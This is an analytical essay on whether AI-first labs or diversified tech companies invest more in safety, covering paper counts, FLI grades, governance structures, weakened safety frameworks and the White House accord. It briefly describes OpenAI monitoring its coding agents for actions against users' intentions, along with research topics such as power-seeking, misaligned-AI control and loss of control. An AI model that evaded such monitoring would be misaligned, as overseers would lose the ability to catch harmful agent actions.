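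Meta runs bug bounties that pay outsiders and cover some catastrophic risks, which the Future of Life Institute counts in its favour. The cost of these bounties depends on how many flaws people report and how much Meta pays for each, so their existence alone does not show how much Meta spends.

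## What published research and independent grades show

Outsiders can't see what a company spends on safety, but they can read its published research. Most alignment papers require a paid researcher, some computing power and a manager's permission, so a long list of papers is reasonable evidence of investment. The Future of Life Institute includes such a list in its Summer 2026 index, which also grades nine developers on their broader safety practices.

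### Counting safety papers

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses how AI companies deal with extreme risks, compiled the list up to July 2025. The institute extended it to the end of May 2026 and added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai. A paper qualifies if it could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. This includes work on interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities and unlearning (making a model worse at some dangerous task). The list excludes research aimed at making models more capable, papers on hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact) and the model cards that companies publish to describe new models.

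| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google DeepMind's total is more than four times Meta's and only six papers short of Anthropic's. The two laboratories' different origins explain the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta better than their companies' sources of income, which are similar, or the size of their research budgets. Alphabet and Meta spent similar amounts on research and development in 2025, yet Google DeepMind published nine of these papers that year and Meta published one.

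Google DeepMind has lost ground to Anthropic, however. It published nearly twice as many papers as Anthropic in 2023 but fewer than half as many in 2025. Most of the change comes from Anthropic's growth. Commercial pressure at Google might also be a cause, but the numbers are small, and Google DeepMind published seven papers in the first five months of 2026, a rate of about 17 a year.

Anthropic is also further ahead when papers are counted per employee. In the year to September 2025, it had roughly 1,900 employees and published 20 papers, or about ten per thousand employees. Google DeepMind, with about 4,000 employees, published about two per thousand. This is partly because Google DeepMind also does a lot of research that has little to do with frontier models, such as its work on proteins. Still, the comparison suggests that Anthropic gives safety research higher priority, even though the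 two companies' totals are similar.

A count also gives every paper the same weight. In April 2025 Google DeepMind's safety team published a detailed plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. The team proposed that the company release a model only with a structured argument that the model can't cause such harm, or that the company would catch it trying. A plan like that may have taken far more work than a single experiment, but it still counts as one paper.

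### Work that never becomes a paper

Delaney and colleagues, who also relied on published papers in their 2024 study of safety research at three companies, give several reasons why a company might keep its work private. A method that makes a model safer can also make it more capable, so publishing it may help competitors or foreign governments. Some researchers don't want to spend weeks writing a paper. The risk of publishing also varies by topic. Interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, but a paper on defences against attack may show attackers how to get past them. A company that specialises in such defences could therefore look less productive than it is.

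The zeros in the table need the same caution. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal strategy for existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. It has not published the strategy, so nobody outside the company can judge it. The institute also credits Z.ai with some safety research built into its products.

Secrecy could distort the comparison between the groups because AI-first laboratories probably have more reason to publish. Delaney and colleagues expect a reputation for safety to attract both customers and talented staff. A laboratory that sells models to cautious businesses benefits in both ways, so Anthropic's papers also help it sell Claude. Meta's customers mostly buy advertising and are unlikely to read alignment papers. The difference in the number of papers may therefore exaggerate the difference in safety work.

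But for most of this period Meta gave its best models away and had almost no model sales to protect, so it is unlikely to have withheld many safety results to preserve a commercial advantage. A low total is therefore stronger evidence of little research at Meta than it would be at a company that guards its methods.

Tools are another gap in the count. The rules allow for code, data and model weights, but nearly all of those on the list accompanied a paper. A company that released a useful safety filter without writing it up might get no credit. The Future of Life Institute notes elsewhere that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai give outside researchers deep access to their models by publishing the weights. DeepSeek also releases checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, which researchers can use to study how a behaviour develops. These releases help safety research,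 but the companies presumably had other reasons for publishing their weights, so calling that safety investment is a stretch.

Direct support for outside researchers is a clearer case. The institute reports that Google DeepMind gives out $5 million to $15 million a year in grants for safety research. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI also provide mentors for MATS, a programme that trains people in alignment research. The institute found no mentoring programme or safety grants at Meta, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, although Meta gave outside testers several versions of Muse Spark before its release. Here too Google DeepMind resembles Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading AI-first laboratories, while the other AI-first laboratories do no better than Meta.

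### Which topics companies study

The 80 papers in Delaney and colleagues' study date from January 2022 to July 2024 and fall under nine of the eleven topics they looked for.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to strange or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
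| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Model organisms (deliberately misbehaving models) | 1 |
| Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control of AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

Human feedback and robustness, the two topics with the most obvious value to a product, account for just over half of the papers. Three papers in total cover the topics that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. All three companies seem to have favored research with commercial value, whether they sold models or belonged to an advertising company.

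The largest topic fits the pattern less neatly because it includes research on debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person judges which is right. Debate might one day help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but it did not improve the chatbots on sale in 2024. So the companies did the research for some of the 31 papers even though it had little immediate commercial value.

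These figures are out of date, and at least one of the gaps has begun to close. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. By 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was using one of its strongest reasoning models to monitor its staff's coding agents for actions that conflicted with a user's intentions or company rules. Companies may take up a neglected topic once they depend on AI agents. That reason applies to Google and Meta as much as to OpenAI, since all three have code to protect.

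Delaney and colleagues also show how much a count depends on method. Their first version missed relevant papers because of an error in their code, which they later corrected. They counted a paper if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there, and they left out Google Brain until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023. Even so, their rate of 2.6 papers a month for the three companies is close to the 2.3 a month on Stein-Perlman's list for 2023 and 2024.

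Neither count covers Microsoft, Amazon, Apple or Nvidia. Delaney and colleagues said Microsoft, Meta and the rest of Google might also have qualified, but included only the three companies they considered the leading developers. Any conclusion about diversified companies drawn from these papers is therefore based on Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and, since February 2026, xAI.

### Comparing the groups

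The Future of Life Institute also asked seven experts to grade the nine developers in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The overall grade is the average across the six areas, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

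The two areas closest to safety investment in the narrow sense are Risk Assessment, which mostly concerns tests for dangerous capabilities, and Existential Safety, which includes alignment research. Their averages are approximate because the institute published only letter grades for them.

| Measure | AI-first laboratories (5) | Diversified developers (4) | Diversified, without Google DeepMind (3) |
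|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of papers | 14.8 | 13.25 | 4.3 |
| Median number of papers | 0 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Overall grade | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| Risk Assessment | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Existential Safety | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The group averages are close, but they depend heavily on one company in each group. Excluding Google DeepMind puts the diversified developers well behind. Excluding Anthropic instead lowers the AI-first laboratories' averages to seven papers and a grade of 0.99, which puts them behind. Three of the five AI-first laboratories have no papers on the list, so the group's median is zero and its average is a poor guide to the typical laboratory.

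The result also depends on how xAI is classified. It counts as diversified because SpaceX bought it in February 2026, but it was AI-first for almost all of the period the list of papers covers. If xAI is moved to the AI-first group, the diversified developers lead by 17.7 papers to 12.3, and by 1.40 to 1.21 on the overall grade. The comparison can't support a general rule, because reclassifying one company reverses it.

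The best evidence that diversified companies do less on safety comes from the American-owned developers, which compete for many of the same customers under similar laws. The AI-first companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have an average grade of 2.47, while the diversified ones, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, average 1.33. Anthropic and OpenAI also hold the top two places, but with only five companies, that would happen one time in ten if the two labels were assigned at random. Counting xAI as AI-first narrows the gap in average grades to 1.86 against 1.67 and nearly eliminates the gap in papers (24.7 against 24.5).

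Grades differ more by country than by core business. The five American-owned developers average 1.78, and the three Chinese ones average 0.74. Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud's grade is almost the same as Z.ai's and higher than DeepSeek's. Alibaba is also the only one of the three with any papers on the list.

Nine companies are enough to disprove a universal claim about core business and safety research. Google DeepMind is funded by advertising and publishes a great deal of safety research, while Mistral sells models and publishes none that qualifies. But nine companies are too few to isolate the effect of the core business, because they also differ in country, age, whether they publish their weights, and how much they tell outsiders. Even if each of those four differences were a simple yes or no, there would be 16 possible combinations, most of them with no company, and no two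 developers differ only in how they earn their money.

The papers and the grades aren't independent evidence either, because the experts saw the list of papers before they graded Existential Safety. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest in that category only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers.

### How the grades have moved

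Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, because its country and core business usually stay the same. The Future of Life Institute has published comparable scores about every six months since July 2025.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
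| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 |

Meta is the clearest case. Its score rose by a quarter between July 2025 and July 2026, while advertising still brought in nearly all of its revenue. Its grades went up for risk assessment, safety framework, governance and information sharing, but its existential safety grade remained an F. Something other than the core business must have changed. Meta had put Alexandr Wang in charge of its AI work in mid-2025, and the experts noticed a change in the company's attitude towards the risks of advanced AI after the leadership reshuffle. New laws were also taking effect in California and Europe. The grades can't show whether the new leadership or the new laws mattered more, but both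 fit the view that leaders and law influence safety more than the source of revenue does.

Meta's climb from sixth place to fourth is less impressive than its score, because it would have come fourth in July 2026 even with its old score of 1.10. xAI and Z.ai had both fallen below that score.

A simpler explanation for part of Meta's rise is that it answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. In December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai had answered, and they took the top five places. Seven months later, Meta had answered and xAI had not. The companies that answered took the top five places again, with Meta replacing xAI.

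This doesn't prove that answering the questionnaire raises a grade. A company with good safety practices has more to say about them, and Meta also published a fuller safety framework in April 2026. The pattern is also weak, since Z.ai finished only 0.01 above Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer. But the institute warns that it often can't tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it. Any company can raise its grade by disclosing work it was already doing, without investing more in safety.

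xAI's fall might seem to support the argument about core business, because it came soon after the sale to SpaceX. DeepSeek's score fell slightly further over the same months, however, and nobody bought DeepSeek. The experts also criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including minors. Those reports concern how xAI ran its product, and SpaceX's rocket revenue is an unlikely cause.

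The gap between the groups varies at least as much as the individual scores. With xAI counted as AI-first throughout, the diversified developers were 0.02 ahead in July 2025, 0.27 behind in December 2025 and 0.19 ahead in July 2026. Some of that change came from adding Alibaba Cloud in the December edition and Mistral in the July 2026 edition.

Changes in the grading add to the uncertainty. Two of the eight experts who graded in December 2025 had left by the next edition, and one new expert had joined. The institute also added two indicators to its "Current Harms" area, one on serious incidents and the other on military use. Meta's grade in that area fell from D+ to D-, and one expert cited its poor record on children's safety. Much of that record concerns social media, so Meta may have lost marks for a harm that has little to do with frontier models.

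### The institute as a judge

The Future of Life Institute says it publishes the index's grades to create "reputational pressure" on companies to raise their standards. When the December 2025 edition came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and were lobbying against binding rules, The American Bazaar reported. A campaigning organisation has a reason to give low grades, because they strengthen its case for regulation.

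The institute's staff collect the evidence, but outside experts decide the grades, and the institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest. The experts include respected researchers such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Several also have strong public positions. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. If the experts graded every company harshly, all the scores would be lower, but the comparison between the groups would not change.

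The choice of indicators is a more serious problem because it can favour one group. One indicator is whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, while the institute says little more about Google DeepMind than that it is a for-profit company within Google. Using that indicator as evidence that AI-first laboratories invest more would be circular. Companies also get credit for supporting AI safety laws, answering the institute's own questionnaire, or endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. Whether a company does these things is not a reliable sign of how much it spends on safety.

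In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute also used the index to advise Meta to be more cautious about releasing open weights. That conflicts with Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that open models are safer, though by July 2025 he too was calling for care over what to release. Mistral, which publishes open models, said after coming last that the index didn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. But Mistral passed up a chance to explain what it does instead when it did not answer the questionnaire. Its complaint also doesn't explain its weak results on safety benchmarks, which test how a model behaves.

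Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers a narrower subject, scoring 13 developers on how much they reveal about their models. Its ranking is different but shows no clearer division by core business. The five developers that publish weights scored higher on average than the eight that don't. But Alibaba and Meta, both diversified, were in the bottom half along with DeepSeek, which is AI-first. On basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture, Amazon and Google scored zero, as did OpenAI, Mistral and xAI.

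## Who can stop a release: ownership, boards and safety frameworks

A company can publish good safety research and still release a dangerous model if the people who object have no power to stop the release. Shareholders have some of that power because they elect the directors. The directors, the executives and any safety officer whose approval the company requires hold the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual legal structures that are meant to protect a mission from investors. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations whose founders hold most of the votes. If legal structure matters, it should have changed at least some decisions.

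### Who chooses the directors

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it began. This status protects directors who put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. In a listed company, they must own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People whom a dangerous model might harm can't sue on these grounds unless they are also large shareholders.

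The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic designed the trust so that they could choose a majority of the company's directors. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees don't decide on individual releases. If they think the company is becoming reckless, their main remedy is to change the board.

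Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call Anthropic's trust "genuinely innovative" but think the company could do more. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its content decisions, so they are recommending a model they are part of. They argue that overseers need secure funding, control over their own membership and the power to make binding decisions. They also want overseers to publish their decisions and apply standards that the company can't change for convenience. Anthropic's trustees control their own membership, but they don't publish rulings on particular models.

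OpenAI has a more direct check on releases. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares after the October 2025 restructuring. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand more safeguards or halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own rules would allow. The committee's independence is less certain, because nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring.

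When Google bought DeepMind, it promised an ethics board, but the board's members were never publicly listed. DeepMind's founders then negotiated for years for a separate legal structure, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting one. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but Alphabet's chief executive and board can overrule him. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes and can replace that board.

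xAI gave up its special status voluntarily. Elon Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form much like Anthropic's. By May 2024 it had dropped that status, in the same year that Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. SpaceX bought xAI less than two years later. A benefit corporation whose owner no longer wants the duty can evidently get rid of it quite easily.

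| Developer | Who chooses most directors | Main check on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | A Responsible Scaling Officer, with outside reviews of risk reports |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, through Alphabet | Alphabet's executives |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | A board committee, promised in August 2026 |
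| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | No defined authority |

The Future of Life Institute found weaknesses even where a check exists. OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks before they reach the board. At Google DeepMind, the institute could not tell which body, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have neither a mission trust nor a majority owner. Each of their ordinary shares carries one vote, so outside investors could in principle replace a reckless board. But investors who bought the shares for profit are more likely to complain about a delayed release than a rushed one.

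### How Zuckerberg controls Meta

Zuckerberg holds 13.4 percent of Meta's shares and 60.6 percent of its votes, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. Most of his shares are Class B, which carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares that other investors buy carry one. If a founder owns a fraction f of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else owns one-vote shares, then

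*founder's share of the votes = 10f / (1 + 9f)*

With f = 0.134, the formula gives 60.7 percent, very close to Zuckerberg's actual voting share. He would keep his majority until his stake fell to one eleventh of the company, or about 9.1 percent.

In October 2026 Meta weakened even that limit by creating Class C shares, which carry no votes. Shareholders will receive one for every share they already own, and Meta can issue more to raise money for AI without reducing Zuckerberg's control. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) explains that his holding companies, with 56.1 percent of the votes, approved the change in writing. No other shareholder's approval was necessary.

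A special committee of independent directors reviewed the plan and proposed ending Zuckerberg's extra votes if he died, became disabled, left Meta or gave up much of his stake. CNA reports that he indicated he wouldn't support this or any other change that would cost him control. The committee unanimously recommended the plan. This is the best recent evidence of what independent directors can do when Zuckerberg disagrees with them. They can bargain, but he can block any change that needs shareholders' votes.

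The plan limits how quickly he can sell. At first, only 20 percent of the Class C shares that he and certain people connected to him receive can be sold. If he sold 20 percent of his own, his stake would fall to about 12.1 percent, and his votes would stay the same. Without the limit, he could sell all his Class C shares, halve his stake to 6.7 percent and still control the company.

The size of Zuckerberg's stake affects his incentive to prevent an accident. Meta is worth about $1.8 trillion, so his 13.4 percent is worth roughly $240 billion, and an accident that wiped out a tenth of the company's value would cost him about $24 billion. If his stake were half as large, he would lose about $12 billion but have just as much power over the next release.

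Alphabet used the same device earlier. Google announced non-voting shares in 2012 and issued them in 2014, after settling a shareholder lawsuit. The settlement left the founders in control but promised investors compensation if the new shares traded well below the voting ones.

### The committee Meta promised

In his August 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be "a sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed". He said Meta was therefore "implementing a governance structure" in which its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He encouraged other laboratories, whose chief executives he said all had extensive authority over releases, to do the same.

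Approving the criteria would give directors a veto over the rules, which would be a real change. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had pointed out that Meta's safety framework gave the board no power over deployment. Meta had a committee whose duties included AI, but the *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) limits it to assisting the board and overseeing compliance.

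The promise is less clear about individual models. Reviewing a release could mean approving it in advance or checking it afterwards, and Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, describes this part as an audit. A later check might be enough for a chatbot that Meta can withdraw, but it would be of little use for a model with open weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Zuckerberg also didn't explain what would happen if the directors found a release broke the rules.

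Heath calls the new committee "a meaningful internal check", but he doesn't think Zuckerberg is giving up control, since his votes effectively let him decide who sits on the board. Let a be the chance that Zuckerberg himself would stop a dangerous release, and b the chance that the committee would stop one he had allowed. Then

*chance that someone stops it = a + (1 − a) × b*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Zuckerberg has a 60 percent chance of stopping a release that should be stopped. If the committee has a 50 percent chance of stopping one he wrongly allows, the overall chance rises to 80 percent. But if he picks directors who judge risks much as he does, the committee's chance might be only 10 percent, and the overall chance would rise to just 64 percent. Directors who share his views therefore add little safety, even if they are honest and well informed.

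Meta doesn't appear to have published a charter or a list of members for the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee had any say over the two large models Meta released in October. A published decision on either model would be better evidence of the committee's influence than the August promise.

### The White House accord

A second promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers companies in both groups. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four of the six earn most of their money from something other than AI models and services. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple are not on the list.

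The accord is a single page and binds nobody legally. In Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm notes that Trump himself described the approach as "self-policing". Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
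2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The fourth layer could help a safety team whose executives ignore it, because the team's reports would also reach directors. But a duty to see that a problem is fixed is weaker than the power to block a release until it is. OpenAI's committee already has that power, so the accord sets a lower standard for OpenAI's directors than the company's own structure does.

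The auditor may not be very independent either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. A company can therefore choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her own firm sells AI assessments, so it could gain from stricter rules about who may do them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had a related worry about the existing outside tests of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the two companies pay for.

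By early December the companies had agreed on little more than dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they would hire an auditor by the end of the month and "aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by the same January date. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), so a company that misses a deadline probably faces embarrassment at most. By contrast, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits.

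If the companies keep their promises, the accord should make the two groups more alike. Meta and SpaceX would gain a board committee and an outside auditor, some of which Anthropic and OpenAI already have. None of the four layers depends on how a company earns its money.

### From stopping to mitigating

A board committee also needs a rule to enforce, and for most developers that rule is in the safety framework. In its first framework, Meta wrote that it aimed to keep the risk of catastrophe "within tolerable levels", and it sorted models by how much they would help someone cause a catastrophe. The instruction was to "stop" development if a model reached the critical level, and "do not release" if it reached the level below.

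Meta published the replacement, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, in April 2026. It dropped both instructions in favour of mitigation, which means reducing a risk until the model is acceptable. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) still promises to deploy models only when they meet the framework's standards, so in principle a model can fail. But a team that finds a serious danger now has instructions to reduce it instead of stopping. This could matter under commercial pressure, because people can always claim that one more safeguard will be enough.

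The new framework is stricter in other respects. Meta added loss of control to the risks it tests for, alongside chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The same standards cover open models, closed ones and those that customers reach through a controlled service. Meta also began publishing reports on its tests and the reasons for its release decisions. In the first report, it concluded that Muse Spark did not have enough autonomy to pose a risk of loss of control.

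The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Meta's analysis of how threats could unfold, but criticised the company for keeping its thresholds secret and for weak treatment of chemical and biological risks. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether a model Meta released should have failed.

Three other leading developers also weakened their promises.

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later position |
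|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Pause the scaling" of models if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Consider a pause, depending on competitors (2026) |
| OpenAI | Deploy only models with medium risk or less after safeguards (2023) | "May adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | "Put on hold" deployment or development, or add other protections, if safeguards aren't ready (2024) | Follow the measures partly depending on whether other developers do (2025) |
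| Meta | "Stop" or "do not release" (2025) | Mitigate, then deploy if the model meets the standards (2026) |

All four companies moved in the same direction, although two are AI-first and two are diversified, so their core business can't explain the change. Competition explains it better, since three of the four now refer to what their rivals do. One reviewer, quoted by the institute, thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic had the most detailed framework, so its promise probably influenced others the most.

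One reasonable argument for the new wording is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead, which could leave everyone in more danger. Another is that a weaker promise the company would keep is worth more than a stronger one it would break under pressure.

But conditional promises can all fail at once. Suppose five companies promise to hold back a dangerous type of model, and each has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, whatever the others do. On average, 4.5 of them will. If each promise instead lasts only while the other four companies keep theirs, the first company to break its promise releases the rest, and the chance that all five hold is only 59 percent (0.9 to the fifth power).

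The companies' calls for an international pause carry the same condition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have all supported one, but the Future of Life Institute notes that every version requires well-funded developers in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that others can verify. No company has offered to pause first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a lasting alternative.

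Laws meant to enforce the frameworks may have weakened their wording. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises to stop at a clear threshold is easier to penalize than one that promises only to consider its options. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A rule that also penalized vague frameworks would remove the incentive to write them.

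### Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia

The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia, but Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI developers manage risk, included all three in their study of twelve companies' safety frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from standards in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave credit for what a company had committed to in writing, whether or not it followed through, so a high score doesn't prove that the company is careful.

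The scores were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, scored lowest, at 8 percent. Both are AI-first, so all the diversified companies fell between them.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice on every point |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
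| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies could improve without any new science, for example by appointing risk officers and internal auditors. On having a senior executive responsible for risk, Anthropic scored 75 percent, Microsoft 25 percent, and Amazon and Nvidia zero. Banks and airlines have employed risk officers and auditors for decades, and a company the size of Amazon surely has some for its other risks, so cost is an unlikely reason for not having them for AI.

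All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. A company that defines its limit with a word such as "severe" can decide, after it has seen the test results, that a danger isn't severe. Most of the companies also described measures against loss of control as research still to be done.

Microsoft and Amazon made firmer promises about pausing than some leading AI developers now make. In its 2025 framework, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce, though its own executives decide whether that has happened. Amazon promised not to deploy models above its danger thresholds without suitable safeguards. Neither company had one of the most advanced models at the time, so they gave up little by making these promises. The promises would be more impressive if either company kept them through a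 year of competing for first place.

The study dates from December 2025. Meta and Anthropic have rewritten their frameworks since then, and both changes could alter their scores.

### Employees who object

Outsiders usually learn that a company has ignored its own framework only if an employee tells them. A whistleblowing policy sets out how staff can report a problem and how the company will protect them. The Future of Life Institute scored four companies' policies, giving Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. By this measure, Google is level with the two AI-first laboratories and Meta is somewhat behind.

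Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their policies for reporting concerns. Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed details in other ways, including through the institute's survey. The reviewers credited the policies for offering several ways to report a concern, some of them anonymous, and for covering breaches of a safety framework. The policies are much weaker on what happens after a report, such as how the company must investigate it, and even the best companies scored close to zero on this.

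How a company has treated people who spoke out probably matters more than its whistleblowing policy, because someone deciding whether to report a rushed safety test will presumably pay more attention to past cases. The reviewers thought Meta's policy reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. They also cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and a disputed dismissal at OpenAI.

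Three of the four indicators behind the institute's governance grades concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns legal structure. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. Converted to points, the AI-first laboratories average 1.0, only slightly above the diversified developers' 0.9. Anthropic and OpenAI, the only two with a legal structure built around a mission, came first and second, but the other three AI-first laboratories failed.

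### Whether legal form has changed a decision

The hardest test of a board's power came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. The directors had the legal power to do this and said he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost the entire staff then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute was not about a particular release, but it showed that a board with full legal authority can still lose to the people who supply the labour and the money. Much of OpenAI's money came from Microsoft, a diversified company.

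Anthropic has not had a public conflict of that kind. It was a public benefit corporation with a trust to protect its mission when it weakened its promise to pause. That structure did not prevent the change, but the trustees may have agreed with it or thought it too minor to justify replacing directors.

Military work gives a similar result. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models but reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic still refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, and lost the contract. The refusal fits Anthropic's legal purpose, and the law would have made it hard for shareholders to punish the directors for it. But Dario Amodei personally agreed with the refusal and might have made the same decision at an ordinary corporation, where directors also have wide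 freedom to turn down business they think will do harm.

A legal structure can affect releases in ways outsiders never see, because executives who expect a committee to reject a release may not propose it, or may spend another month on tests first. But it is hard to point to a frontier model that stayed unreleased because a trust, a foundation or a board committee overruled the executives. Until there is such a case, these structures are best seen as protection for leaders who already want to be careful, since their ability to restrain other leaders has not yet been proven.

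### A controlling owner can choose caution

Zuckerberg's control of Meta can help safety as well as harm it. Other shareholders cannot dismiss him for missing a quarterly sales target, so he could delay a model for a year if he thought it dangerous. The head of a company with widely held shares would be more likely to lose the job for doing that. Zuckerberg has used this freedom to spend more on AI than investors liked, and when he sets a priority, his staff follow it quickly. He also has far more of his own money at risk than a hired manager would.

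Page and Brin also have the votes at Alphabet to hold back a Google DeepMind model, and nobody could outvote them. Musk has similar control at SpaceX, but xAI still received a failing grade for governance, so this control does not guarantee good governance.

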